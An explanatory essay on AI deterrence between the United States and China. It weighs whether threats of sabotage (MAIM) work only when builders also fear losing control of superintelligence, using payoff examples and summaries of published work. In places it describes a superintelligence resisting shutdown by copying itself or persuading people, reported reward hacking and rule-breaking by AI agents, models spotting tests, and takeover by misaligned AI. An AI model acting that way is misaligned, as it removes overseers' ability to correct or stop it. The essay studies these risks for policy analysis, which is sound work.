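# Shared fear of losing control as a foundation for AI deterrence

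## Two fears that could hold back a state building superintelligence

AI deterrence is the idea that states can stop one another from building dangerously powerful artificial intelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt. It borrows from nuclear strategy, and those who write about it mostly have the United States and China in mind. A government might hold back because it fears sabotage, or because it fears losing control of the AI it would build. Writers disagree about whether the threat of sabotage is enough by itself or works only on governments that also fear losing control.

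### The basic terms

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. There is no agreed definition, as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) concede in the game-theoretic preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, but most are close to this one. Superintelligence would be well beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the best humans at most cognitive work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice, though for now it remains a theoretical possibility.

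Alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend, is harder than it sounds. Developers train many systems by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for desired behaviour. The reward is only a stand-in for what the developers want, and capable systems often find unintended ways of collecting it. Rendall and colleagues cite reports on the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence that present systems will knowingly break rules in the process. Training also rewards a system for what it does, so its reasons remain largely unknown. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training but lead to different behaviour in use, and the most advanced models can now often tell when someone is testing them.

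Loss of control is a situation in which no human or state can correct or stop a powerful AI system. A superintelligence whose goals were somewhat off could do terrible harm without malice, just by using up resources that people need. Rendall and colleagues argue that people could not count on being able to shut it down. A shutdown would defeat almost any goal the system had, so it would have reason to prevent one, perhaps by spreading copies of itself across the internet or by persuading people to leave it on. People disagree about how likely all this is. Rendall and colleagues quote Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence, which found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large threat to humanity's survival or that it poses none, and governments will have to judge the danger on similarly inconclusive evidence.

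Intelligence recursion is fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, distinguish it from the current use of AI to assist human researchers. They think a recursion could turn a state's lead of a few months into a decisive advantage, one large enough to let it dominate all other states. It would also raise the chance of losing control, because AI systems would be designing ever more capable successors with little human supervision. A government watching a rival start a recursion could reasonably fear either outcome.

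### Deterrence and self-restraint

Hendrycks and Khoja define deterrence as shaping others' perception of risk to influence their behaviour. One state warns another that it will lose more than it gains from a certain act, and the other state refrains if it believes the warning.

Deterrence works only if the threatened party can perceive the threat, weigh the costs and change course. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that a powerful AI outside human control may not respond to threats in this way. Once it can copy itself and secure its own computing power, sanctions, legal liability and even military force may lose their effect on it. So if deterrence can help with superintelligence, it has to do so early, while there are still governments and companies to threaten.

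Self-restraint needs no threat, because the state holds back to avoid hurting itself. Suppose two people decide against storing dynamite in their cellars, one because a neighbour has sworn to break in and flood the place, and the other, who has no such neighbour, because they sleep directly above the cellar. A passer-by who saw the two empty cellars could not tell which owner had which reason. But the first owner will reconsider if the neighbour moves away or the cellar gets a stronger door, while the second will reconsider if they become convinced, rightly or wrongly, that the dynamite is safe.

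Roussel and colleagues base their case for self-restraint on the fact that losing control of a superintelligence would threaten the developer and its rival alike. They therefore call uncontrolled superintelligence a "public cost". If governments judge the danger to be large enough compared with what they could gain by winning, pausing is in each state's own interest. Roussel and colleagues do not claim that governments see it this way today, and they write that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited.

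Actual proposals combine the two kinds of holding back. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the political scientist Michael Mazarr proposes basing stability on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. The best-known proposal relies much more on threats.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. The paper proposes a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which states deter a rival's bid for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage it.

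Any state that bids for dominance can expect this threat from rivals with the means to carry it out. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed that accompanied the paper, describes a scenario in which the United States threatens cyberattacks on Chinese data centres, and predicts a similar response from Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin to an American project. Cyberattack is the standard example, but states have other options. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that the data centres behind the most advanced AI are too large and give off too much heat to be easily built underground, which leaves them open to attack with conventional weapons. They also think a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years.

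The threat is meant to stop projects that a rival would see as an imminent danger to its survival. The clearest case Hendrycks and Khoja name is an intelligence recursion. To keep matters from getting out of hand, states would also agree on steps of escalation and make their AI infrastructure more transparent. They would build data centres away from cities so that an attack on one would be less likely to start a wider war.

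The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side strikes first because the other would strike back. The two are less alike than the name suggests, because under MAIM a rival wrecks the project before it can succeed rather than retaliating after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

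In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a state which halts its own AI programme loses essentially as much as one that suffers a MAIM attack. Either way it loses the programme, so a government that wants superintelligence badly enough might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that escalating sabotage would still slow such a government down and force it to spend heavily on protection, and they doubt that any state facing this response would continue regardless of the consequences. The objection is still a good one, and it is a large part of why one might want the builder to have a reason to stop besides the threat of sabotage.

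Another worry is that a rival might not have time to react. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks a recursion could run its course in days or weeks, but Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give it months or years. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, Abecassis also describes a domestic side to the regime, in which a state limits its own AI development and uses the threat of sabotage to make its rivals do the same. A government that keeps to such a limit only because a rival is watching is being deterred, though this can look like self-restraint.

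### Who is in danger, and when

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* considers two outcomes if a state builds superintelligence. The state either keeps control of the system or loses control of it, and different parties have cause for alarm in each case.

| Party | The builder keeps control | The builder loses control |
|---|---|---|
| The builder | Gains, perhaps a decisive advantage | In danger |
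| Its rivals | In danger of subordination or worse | In danger |
| Its allies | Probably safe, but dependent on the builder | In danger |

Rivals are in danger in both columns of the table, which is why the TIME op-ed can say that a Chinese superintelligence would threaten American security whether or not Beijing could control it. An American official therefore doesn't need to know anything about alignment to want the project stopped.

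Fear of dominance is the fear that a rival will keep control of superintelligence and use it to subordinate others. This fear gives other states a motive to sabotage the builder's project. No government feels it about its own project, so it gives the builder no reason to stop, apart from the harm that sabotage would do. It may even give the builder a reason to hurry, since a rival might build superintelligence first.

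Fear of losing control differs from fear of dominance because the builder can have it too. Both fears give rivals a motive for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja note that fear of losing control can also worry the builder's allies. It can persuade the builder to stop even without outside threats.

The table is a simplification, and its left-hand column is especially open to question because it assumes that controlled superintelligence would bring something like a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to protect nuclear deterrents even against a superintelligent adversary, while others think espionage would make any lead short-lived. The builder's "gains" are also open to some doubt. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) counts the undermining of liberal democracy among the dangers of an American race to superintelligence,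 so a government might win the race and its citizens might still be worse off.

Both fears also depend on a government taking superintelligence seriously. Rendall and colleagues suspect that policymakers with no experience of it will dismiss it as science fiction, which would make them less likely to attack a rival's data centres and more careless with their own.

### The shared-fear argument and three answers to it

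The shared-fear argument is that AI deterrence holds only if every rival believes uncontrolled superintelligence threatens its builder too. A government that doesn't believe in the danger won't be restrained by it, even if it is real, and an imaginary danger might restrain many governments. Shared fear is necessary on this view but may not be sufficient, because a state could fear its own creation and race anyway if it feared its rival's more. The fear must also extend to every rival, since one capable and unafraid government could be enough to end the arrangement. The argument is easily confused with a weaker point in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), that MAIM works only if the key players already believe in MAIM. A government could firmly expect sabotage and still dismiss the idea of runaway machines. According to the shared-fear argument, the threat of sabotage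 will not reliably restrain such a government.

Those who accept the argument think that a state with nothing to fear from its own success will keep looking for ways around the threat. The closest published work is more about cooperation than deterrence. Katzke and Futerman argue that the race is a trust game, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. They cite loss of control as one of the dangers. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Root (2026), finds that adding existential and systemic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. The claim that deterrence fails without a fear of losing control goes further than either of these arguments.

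Hendrycks and Khoja's argument for MAIM is closer to the view that fear of dominance is enough. They discuss loss of control at some length, as a danger that ought to alarm everybody, but their main premise is that no great power would let a rival acquire the means to dominate it, even if alignment were easy.

The most pessimistic view is that states will race despite both fears. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe, but each fears the other's victory more. Both keep racing because everyone shares the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the prize. This resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. Roussel and colleagues credit *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*,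 by the RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon, with bringing the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game into a single framework. If they are right, the paper's model is less one-sided than its title.

These positions differ mostly on how governments would behave, including how bad a state would have to think loss of control was before it gave up a chance of winning, and whether Washington and Beijing think it equally bad. One side might come to believe that it had solved alignment, or might have a leader who wanted dominance more than safety. A state might also profess a fear of superintelligence just to slow down a competitor. Even sincere fear may do little good if each side is unsure that the other knows about it. The American decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons is a partial historical test, but no state has yet had to make that choice about superintelligence.

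By late 2026 the question has become practical, because the two leading AI powers have begun to discuss these dangers but have made no binding commitments. Their planned "Super Intelligence Dialogue" has no enforcement or verification, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). President Trump, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, has said he opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. For now, any restraint will have to come from what each government fears and what it thinks the other fears.

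## The case that deterrence needs the builder to be afraid too

Most deterrent threats work because whoever ignores them ends up worse off than whoever obeys. MAIM may not work this way because, as Rehman and colleagues objected in their RAND commentary, a government loses its superintelligence programme whether or not it obeys. According to the shared-fear argument, the government's reason to obey must therefore come from its own fear of what it is building.

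### Losing the programme either way

Nuclear deterrence does not have this problem. A government that launches a nuclear strike can expect to lose cities it would otherwise have kept. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford argues that nuclear deterrence works partly because a counterattack would very likely survive the first strike and very likely succeed. A counterattack that only disabled the attacker's remaining missiles would not deter nearly as well.

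As an illustration, suppose that winning safely is worth 1 to a government and stopping is worth 0. Sabotage works 80% of the time, and when it works the government loses an extra 0.1 in wasted money and damaged equipment. A government that tries anyway can expect 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.12, which is better than stopping. Its rivals would have to succeed about 91% of the time to deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that escalating sabotage would also force a state to spend heavily on protection, which in this example means the extra loss is more than 0.1. But if sabotage leaves the government no worse off than stopping would, any chance of sabotage short of certainty is too low to deter it.

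MIRI's David Abecassis has similar doubts. Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which makes an act likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation even if the act succeeds. Sabotaging an AI project is denial, and Abecassis thinks it would probably delay a project without stopping it. Developers can restore the last good version of a damaged model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. States could compensate with punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, but this would make war more likely.

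Now suppose the same government thinks it has a one in five chance of losing control of the superintelligence. It sets C, the harm from uncontrolled AI, at 2.5, so losing control would be two and a half times as bad as winning safely would be good. Getting past the saboteurs is then worth only 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.3. Even though sabotage is no more effective than before, the whole attempt is now worth 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.1 = −0.02, and the government does better to stop. Because success is worth less, the government would only break even if sabotage worked 75% of the time.

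Two of the RAND commentators have since favoured remedies other than fear. Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and assurance, while Karl Mueller favours resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, and want to prevent conflict without disrupting American technological progress. A country that could ride out a rival's breakthrough would have less need to sabotage that rival's work. It is less clear how much resilience would help against a superintelligence that nobody controlled.

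### What the builder's own fear adds

Fear supports deterrence most directly by lowering the value of cheating, as the numbers above show. A government that cheated would also have to work quickly and secretly, which is a bad way to build something it fears. Rendall and colleagues note that racing leaves less time for alignment work and draws resources away from it. A government that understood this would expect its own secret project to be more dangerous than an open one.

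Fear can also make a builder more likely to believe a rival's threats. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something "ostensibly harmless", but think either might risk war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. A builder who sees no danger in its own project may still suspect a bluff. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing. A builder who thinks the project could kill everyone will find it easier to believe that others would risk a war to stop it.

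A threat to attack a builder's data centres may be less credible to the builder if its rivals fear only its dominance. Rivals facing subordination would also be fighting for their survival, but the builder can try to reassure them. Delaney considers whether the United States could promise not to overthrow foreign governments, perhaps by writing the promise into the rules its AI systems follow, and doubts that such a promise could bind a country that had already won. Still, a hopeful government might persuade itself that its rivals would accept the promise and leave its data centres alone. It could not hope to reassure them this way about a system it might lose control of, because its promises would not govern what the system did once control was lost.

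If a data centre is sabotaged, the builder has to decide whether this is the start of a wider attack or a desperate attempt to prevent a catastrophe. Hendrycks and Khoja, replying to the RAND commentary, argue that calling these threats coercive mistakes self-defence for aggression. The government that has just lost a data centre has to be persuaded of this too, and it is more likely to be persuaded, and less likely to hit back, if it already feared the same catastrophe. Delaney observes that China would probably provoke escalation if it attacked American AI projects while racing ahead with its own. A government frightened enough to attack would probably also accept limits on itself, and Delaney thinks this would make the United States more willing to negotiate.

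Finally, a government has to be able to stop without humiliating itself. Delaney puts the chance that the United States would back down at about 60% if China expected to lose its power and had begun sabotage serious enough to set American AI back by at least six months. One risk is that hawks would call backing down weak. The government could avoid this by saying that it was slowing down because of its own worries about safety. Voters who had heard for years that the danger was imaginary might not believe this explanation, but if they already took the danger seriously, the government would have a respectable reason for backing down.

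Some of these effects don't require the builder to be afraid. A rival's fear of being dominated can make its threats credible and explain why it would resort to sabotage. A cynical government could use safety as an excuse for backing down, if its public believed it. But only the fear of losing control makes the builder value success itself less, and the case for shared fear depends mostly on this effect.

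### Why racing might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman make a broader argument against racing in *The Manhattan Trap*, written in late 2024, the year a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. They accept the racers' main assumption, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, and argue that it is a reason not to race, because the greater the advantage, the more dangerous it is to pursue. A rival who shares this assumption has good reason to attack before the project is finished. A system powerful enough to defeat a great power could also do terrible damage if it escaped, and a hurried project is more likely to let it escape. Whoever did control it could turn it on their fellow citizens.

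This is why Katzke and Futerman call the race a trust game, in which each state does better under mutual restraint than by racing alone. Their reasoning only partly supports the shared-fear argument, because loss of control is only one of the dangers. A government that thought alignment was easy could still accept that racing raises the risk of war.

*Against racing to AGI* develops the trust game in stages. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with payoffs that represent the view they oppose, that a state should race, and then revise them. They ask readers not to put much weight on the numbers beyond their order. Each column below gives the payoffs to one of two states in identical positions.

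| Outcome for the state | The case for racing | After counting the risks of a race | After doubting that a lead brings decisive advantage | After counting the benefits of cooperation and deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both states race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first column is a prisoner's dilemma, in which the state does better by racing whatever its rival does, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 0. The second column accounts for catastrophic risks such as takeover by misaligned AI, deliberate misuse and preventive war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing undermines the safety research that might have made it less dangerous. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Tests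 that reveal a dangerous system are of little use if the developer is under too much competitive pressure to stop.

Counting these risks does not by itself change the game. Racing together is now worth 1 instead of 2, but that is still better than the 0 a state gets by holding back while its rival races. In the third column, the value of racing alone drops to 3 because a lead in AI may not turn into a decisive advantage. Rivals could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres, and an intelligence recursion might leave nobody in control. Racing alone is then no better than mutual restraint, but a state still never does worse by racing than by holding back. Only the last column is a trust game, because it raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, partly on the grounds that deterrence would reduce the risks. Using this table to prove that shared fear makes deterrence possible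 would therefore be circular.

A more frightened government would fill in the table differently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede in a footnote that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's decisive advantage. If so, racing together might be worth well below 0. But a rival racing alone could also cause extinction, so the 0 for that outcome would have to fall too. The choice would then depend on how much danger a second racer adds. If it adds only a little, even a terrified government might decide to race against a rival it was sure it could not stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case because they think it unrealistic. They argue that no actor is certain to race, and that a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

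### What rivals have to believe about each other

*Against racing to AGI* also discusses MAIM. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that the main players "have to share some important foundational beliefs" for the regime to slow AI development without escalation. In particular, each must believe that pressing ahead carries a substantial risk of sabotage or military escalation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this will mostly depend on whether each player thinks its adversaries believe that AI beyond a certain point is either extremely dangerous or a route to decisive advantage.

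Because the condition includes the word "either", an American president could meet it just by recognising that Beijing feared American dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry most about a decision-maker who hasn't realised that a threat is in force, whom nuclear strategists call the person who "doesn't get the word".

Their point does become more demanding when combined with the RAND objection. A builder who expected sabotage would hold back only with some further reason to think the attempt wasn't worth making, and fear of losing control could be that reason. This is probably the best form of the shared-fear argument, though no one has shown that only this fear could provide such a reason. Heavier punishment might provide one too, at a greater risk of war.

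Rendall and colleagues took up the subject again in October 2026, arguing that a race to superintelligence exposes a country to a triple risk. It could fall behind its rival, provoke a war, or see humanity lose control of what it had built. Arms races have always carried the first two risks, but the third is new. International relations scholars usually describe a world without a ruler, in which states must look after themselves. A state with a decisive advantage could become that ruler, but Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence that escaped control might do so instead. They conclude that China and the United States both have a vital interest in averting a race.

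No state has an interest in its rival losing control of a superintelligence, so Rendall and colleagues think every state has reason to share solutions to the alignment problem. They cite a Cold War precedent in which the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A government that feared only dominance would hesitate to help a rival control its superintelligence, because a well-controlled superintelligence in the rival's hands would be what it feared. It would be readier to help if it also feared losing control, and the offer might make its other statements of concern more believable.

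All this concerns states' interests, but deterrence depends on what states believe. Rendall and colleagues' argument could be entirely correct even if the governments that matter don't know it. We need evidence to tell whether those governments take loss of control seriously.

### If everyone is afraid, who needs threats?

If the shared-fear argument is right, deterrence seems to work only where nobody needs it. The argument implies that threats of sabotage won't reliably restrain a government that isn't afraid of losing control. But if every government is afraid, each already has a reason to hold back, and it is hard to see what the threats would add.

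One reply is that fear comes in degrees. The government in the earlier example, with C at 2.5, would have gone ahead without a threat, because an undisturbed attempt was worth 0.3 to it. It stopped because it faced both the danger and the saboteurs. With the other numbers fixed, a government that put C above 4 would stop without any threat, and one that put C below 2 would try despite the sabotage. Between 2 and 4, stopping it takes both fear and threat. The example doesn't establish where real governments would fall.

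This reply is limited, since the range between 2 and 4 exists only because sabotage leaves the government 0.1 worse off than stopping does. If the two are equally bad, the range disappears, and the threat of sabotage makes no difference to what any government decides about its own project. So someone who makes the RAND objection in its strongest form cannot also rely on governments being moderately afraid.

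A better reply is that even frightened governments can distrust each other. Washington and Beijing might both want to stop, yet each might suspect the other of planning a secret breakout. In the last column of the table, a state that holds back gets 5 if its rival also holds back and 0 if its rival races. A state that races gets 3 if its rival holds back and 1 if its rival also races. If we take these numbers literally, holding back is better only if the chance that the rival will do the same is more than one in three. But if a state that holds back can wreck a cheating rival's project, and this raises its worst payoff from 0 to 1, holding back is at least as good as racing whatever the rival does.

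Here the threat reassures the state that makes it, because that state can stop without having to trust its rival. The RAND objection doesn't apply, since the threat doesn't need to make cheating more painful than stopping. It only has to prevent a rival that cheats from succeeding, or delay it long enough for the other side to respond, which may be easier. Abecassis reports that in tabletop exercises the players for the United States and China have commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but that he has not yet seen sabotage halt development. A long delay might still be enough for a state that wants to stop but worries about a rival's head start.

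The state also has to detect cheating. Delaney thinks a MAIM regime's survival over several years depends crucially on verification, because without it each side feels pressure to break out first. Supporters of MAIM suggest that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, since a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't detect without inspectors. Shared fear offers a way to avoid this problem, because frightened states might agree to inspections for the reassurance. But they could still be reluctant to let inspectors near their most valuable secrets.

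Reassurance of this kind is more like enforcing an agreement than like MAIM as proposed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat enforcement as a form of cooperation and give severe economic sanctions as their example. A state that wanted only to be sure its rival had stopped might not need to threaten missile strikes. Threats can also destroy the trust they are meant to replace. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum hope that deterrence would provide time and that cooperation would make better use of it, but they acknowledge that a hostile enough standoff could end most cooperation. They also raise the possibility that states in such a standoff would train their AI systems to prevail over an enemy, and that systems trained this way would be more inclined to seek power. In that case, deterrence based on the fear of losing control could make losing control more likely. They leave open whether states should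 pursue deterrence at all.

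## The case that fear of a rival's dominance is enough

The best-known advocates of AI deterrence, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), base their case in *Superintelligence Strategy* on the danger to rivals, so it doesn't depend on the builder of superintelligence being afraid of it. They argue that a powerful AI endangers rivals' survival whether its builder loses control of it or keeps control and can then do what it likes with them. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project without knowing which will happen, and a builder that understands this has reason not to start.

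But an official in a rival state who is sure that the builder will keep control faces only half of the dilemma, the threat of the builder's dominance. For that official, the case for deterrence depends entirely on whether a controlled superintelligence would really be so threatening.

### Why a controlled superintelligence would alarm rivals

Hendrycks and colleagues describe two degrees of military superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries while leaving nuclear deterrence intact, for example by suddenly destroying their critical infrastructure with a cyberweapon. A "strategic monopoly", their term for a decisive advantage, would upset the nuclear balance. For example, an AI might locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design a missile defence that left the enemy unable to strike back. Hendrycks and Khoja put less weight on any one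 weapon than on how quickly a state with far better AI could invent and field new ones, since a rival that countered one weapon would soon face another.

Delaney is less sure that nuclear deterrence would fail. Governments can keep nuclear command systems disconnected from outside networks, and even a clever attack, such as sending tiny drones to block missile launchers, might leave dozens of warheads ready to fire. But deterrence depends on what China expects, and Delaney thinks there is about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. Losing nearly all its power means that either the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power.

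In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that even people who dismiss the risk of human extinction from AI should see imminent superintelligence as an existential threat to the power of everyone who isn't developing it. He thinks they are very wrong to dismiss that risk.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite the early nuclear age as evidence that states act on this kind of fear. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. These cases show that a rival's rise can make people contemplate extreme measures, but also that they can then live with the result, since nobody attacked and both countries became nuclear powers. The American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme, to which Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM,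 went much further, but Iran could not answer with nuclear weapons.

### What the builder has to believe

In Hendrycks and colleagues' account, a state can expect sabotage if any rival believes that the state's AI project poses an unacceptable risk. The state doesn't have to share this belief to be deterred. Even if it is certain that it has solved alignment and that its rivals' fears are irrational, it can be deterred if it believes they will sabotage the project, for example by cutting the power to a data centre.

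The word "any" also reverses one worry about shared fear, which is that one capable government that isn't afraid could be enough to end the arrangement. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, one that is afraid could be enough to enforce it. This makes deterrence less fragile in one respect, but it also gives the most nervous government something like a veto. That government might go further than sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

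Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation that starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with a model or hackers degrade its training so that the finished system performs poorly. Next come open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. A builder might blame the early damage on bad luck, since training runs are unpredictable even without sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja don't think this matters much, because the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody can tell who was responsible. It seems less likely that damage that looks accidental would lead the builder to expect escalation.

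Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states will restrain themselves. They reject a voluntary moratorium because military planners want the capabilities it would rule out, such as hacking, and because each side would suspect the other of working in secret. They expect that, without the threat of force, some states would break their treaties and start an intelligence recursion. They want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty kept both superpowers open to attack. A state that did not fear losing control of its own AI could accept such an agreement, but only to keep its rival's data centres exposed as well.

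### When the builder carries on regardless

So far, this argument explains why rivals would attack more clearly than why the builder would stop. If a government loses as much by stopping as by being sabotaged, as the RAND commentators objected, a confident one might as well risk continuing.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply by imagining a state that pursues superintelligence regardless of the consequences. Its rivals respond with gradually harsher sabotage, which shows how worried they are and how much further they are prepared to go. They reserve their worst threats for the riskiest methods, especially recursion, which gives the state a reason to choose safer ones. The state also has to spend heavily on protection even if no attack comes. If it fortifies its project and refuses to negotiate, its rivals will have ample evidence of its intentions and can consider "sober next steps". Hendrycks and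 Khoja don't specify these steps, but the escalation ladder ends in missile strikes and wider hostilities.

The cost of protection against sabotage can deter a builder that doesn't fear losing control, depending on how well the protection works. In the earlier example, winning safely was worth 1, sabotage worked 80% of the time, and successful sabotage meant an extra loss of 0.1 for the builder. A builder with no fear of losing control valued the attempt at 0.12 and went ahead. Now suppose it must also spend 0.15 on protection, whether or not anybody attacks. If the protection is useless, the attempt is worth 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.03, and the builder stops even though it fears only sabotage. If the protection reduces the success rate of sabotage to 70%, the attempt is worth 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.1 − 0.15 = 0.08, and the builder goes ahead.

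The reply therefore works only if protecting data centres isn't worthwhile, and Hendrycks and colleagues give reasons to think it isn't. Putting a large data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The data centre would be hard to expand later, and burying it would not protect it from hackers or disloyal staff. Rivals could also sabotage it during the extra years of construction. A government might still pay if it thought it would gain world dominance, and several hundred billion dollars no longer looks prohibitive. Four American companies alone planned to spend about $725 billion on capital investment in 2026.

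Another defense of MAIM is that the builder needn't be persuaded. If rivals can keep breaking the project, superintelligence arrives late whatever the builder wants. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence, and they hope to delay it for some years until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement. Fear of dominance might well be enough to achieve that delay. But this is closer to a long campaign of sabotage between nuclear powers than to deterrence, and the builder would spend those years looking for a way to escape the sabotage.

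Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will expect disempowerment, a 60% chance that it will carry out serious sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. If these steps are largely independent, the chance that all three happen is about 25%. The figures are personal judgements, and they don't isolate fear of dominance, because Delaney counts takeover by a misaligned superintelligence among the reasons for China to expect disempowerment. Still, they show how a plausible argument can become doubtful when it needs several steps to hold.

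China might not be alarmed by the prospect of American dominance. According to Delaney, influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Beijing might also expect to catch up quickly by stealing American models, which would make sabotage seem unnecessary. Hendrycks and Khoja think we should assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the stakes as American ones. They add that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI projects or prepare cyberattacks against them, since this is their job even when the stakes are low. That is a good reason to expect agencies to prepare attacks, but it doesn't show that leaders would order them.

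### Where the argument relies on losing control

Although their argument rests mostly on fear of dominance, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on loss of control when they decide what states should deter. Their main example is recursion. They imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year, and a rival would have good reason to fear being left behind.

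Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that nobody knows how to control such a process. Existing safeguards are only moderately reliable, and each new generation of AI would need new ones. Developers can't rehearse the later stages without risking the disaster they are trying to prevent, and if they lose control they may not get another chance. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that even with the best existing safeguards, losing control of a full-speed recursion is "highly likely and the default".

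A government that believed it would probably lose control of a recursion would hardly need a rival's threats to deter it. Hendrycks and colleagues think it might go ahead anyway if losing to an adversary seemed even worse. But they also concede that, if states don't coordinate, each one's decision to start a recursion will depend on how likely it is to lose control. They must mean how likely each state thinks this is, since no government can act on a figure it doesn't have. So if nothing else holds a state back, its decision depends on how much it fears losing control.

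This is most of what the shared-fear argument claims. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that MAIM is meant to give a state with too little fear of its own AI a reason to fear sabotage instead. That would be a complete answer if sabotage were certain to work. If it isn't, a government has to weigh its chance of getting past the saboteurs and what it would gain, and how dangerous it thinks its own AI is matters again.

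The risk of losing control also gives more countries a reason to object. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that a recursion would give even the builder's allies good reason for grave concern. Friendly governments are unlikely to attack an American data centre, but they can protest and withhold cooperation, and some supply essential parts of the chip industry. Washington would also find it harder to dismiss a warning from London or Tokyo as an attempt to slow America down.

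### How the two fears restrain differently

As with the two cellar owners, the difference between the two fears would appear when circumstances changed.

| Question | Fear of dominance | Fear of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response? | A rival's growing lead, or a method that could produce one | A dangerous method, whoever uses it |
| Who is the target? | The leading rival | Any builder, including an ally or a state's own companies |
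| Does sharing the technology help? | Yes, if it keeps the gap small | Only if it makes AI easier to control |
| Do promises of good conduct help? | A little, but a state that has won can break them | No, because the builder can't answer for a system it doesn't control |
| Do allies object? | Probably not much | Yes |
| Does solving alignment end it? | No, and it may make it worse | Mostly, if others trust the solution and every builder uses it |

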